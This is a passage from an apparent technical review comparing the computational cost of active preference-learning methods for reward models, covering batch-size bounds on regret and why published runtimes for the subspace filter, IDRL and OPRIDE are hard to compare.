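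The last two numbers exceed the entire budget of 60 queries. A learner using either method would have to choose every question using only the eight initial labels, so it would lose the advantage of updating after each answer. If each answer takes ten minutes, however, Laplace finishes each update before the judge finishes one question, and MCMC needs batches of only two. Slow judgements therefore favour elaborate estimates, because each saved label is worth more and the computer has more time to work while the judge answers.

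How much a larger batch harms learning is harder to say. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give one of the few explicit trade-offs. Their learner starts a new batch once the determinant of its information matrix has grown by a factor of $1+C$. The number of batches over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{m}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{T\,G^2}{\lambda m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of reward features, $G$ limits the size of a trajectory's summed features, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bound on regret grows with $\sqrt{1+C}$. Waiting for the determinant to quadruple instead of double therefore halves the maximum number of batches and raises the regret bound by 41%.

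Batches also get longer as learning proceeds. With ten features, $G^2/\lambda = 100$ and a doubling threshold, there are at most 133 batches in 1,000 rounds and 166 in 10,000, so the average batch lasts at least 7 rounds in the shorter run and at least 60 in the longer one. Batching reduces the judge's work more than the computation, because the learner still trains a new policy in every round.

### Which runtimes are comparable?

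The published runtimes for the filter, IDRL and OPRIDE range from 12 minutes to 80 hours, but they cover different work on different machines.

| Method | Hardware | Reward model | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter and its baselines | A node with eight RTX A6000s, shared between jobs | Two hidden layers of 64 units | Learning the reward, without training a policy |
| IDRL on locomotion tasks | One GPU of unstated type | Two hidden layers of 64 units | The whole online run, including four policies |
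| OPRIDE | One RTX 3090 | Transformer | Training the reward functions and the final policy |

The times reported for OPRIDE and the filter cover different work, so dividing them by the number of queries doesn't give a fair comparison. OPRIDE's hour for ten queries works out to about 30 times as long per query as the filter's 12 minutes for 60. But OPRIDE's time, unlike the filter's, includes training a final policy, which takes the same time however many queries the learner makes, and may leave out the critics that choose the queries.

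Comparing methods within a single study is safer than comparing them across studies. The extra 60 hours for IDRL, for example, come from runs on the same tasks with the same number of comparisons. But Zhou and Biyik used a different software library for each of filtering, Laplace and MCMC, so the differences in runtime partly reflect the libraries.

Small networks are also a poor guide to how much compute these methods need on large ones. Going from 5,569 parameters to a million multiplies the compute for retraining by about 180, but the compute for inverting a full Hessian by nearly 6 million. If the last layer keeps the same number of weights, inverting its Hessian takes no longer.

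Converting old runtimes into current prices adds another error, because the break-even figures for IDRL assume that a run would take as long on an A100 or a B200 as on the original GPU. A newer GPU might shorten the run considerably, or hardly at all if most of the time was spent simulating the robot on CPUs.
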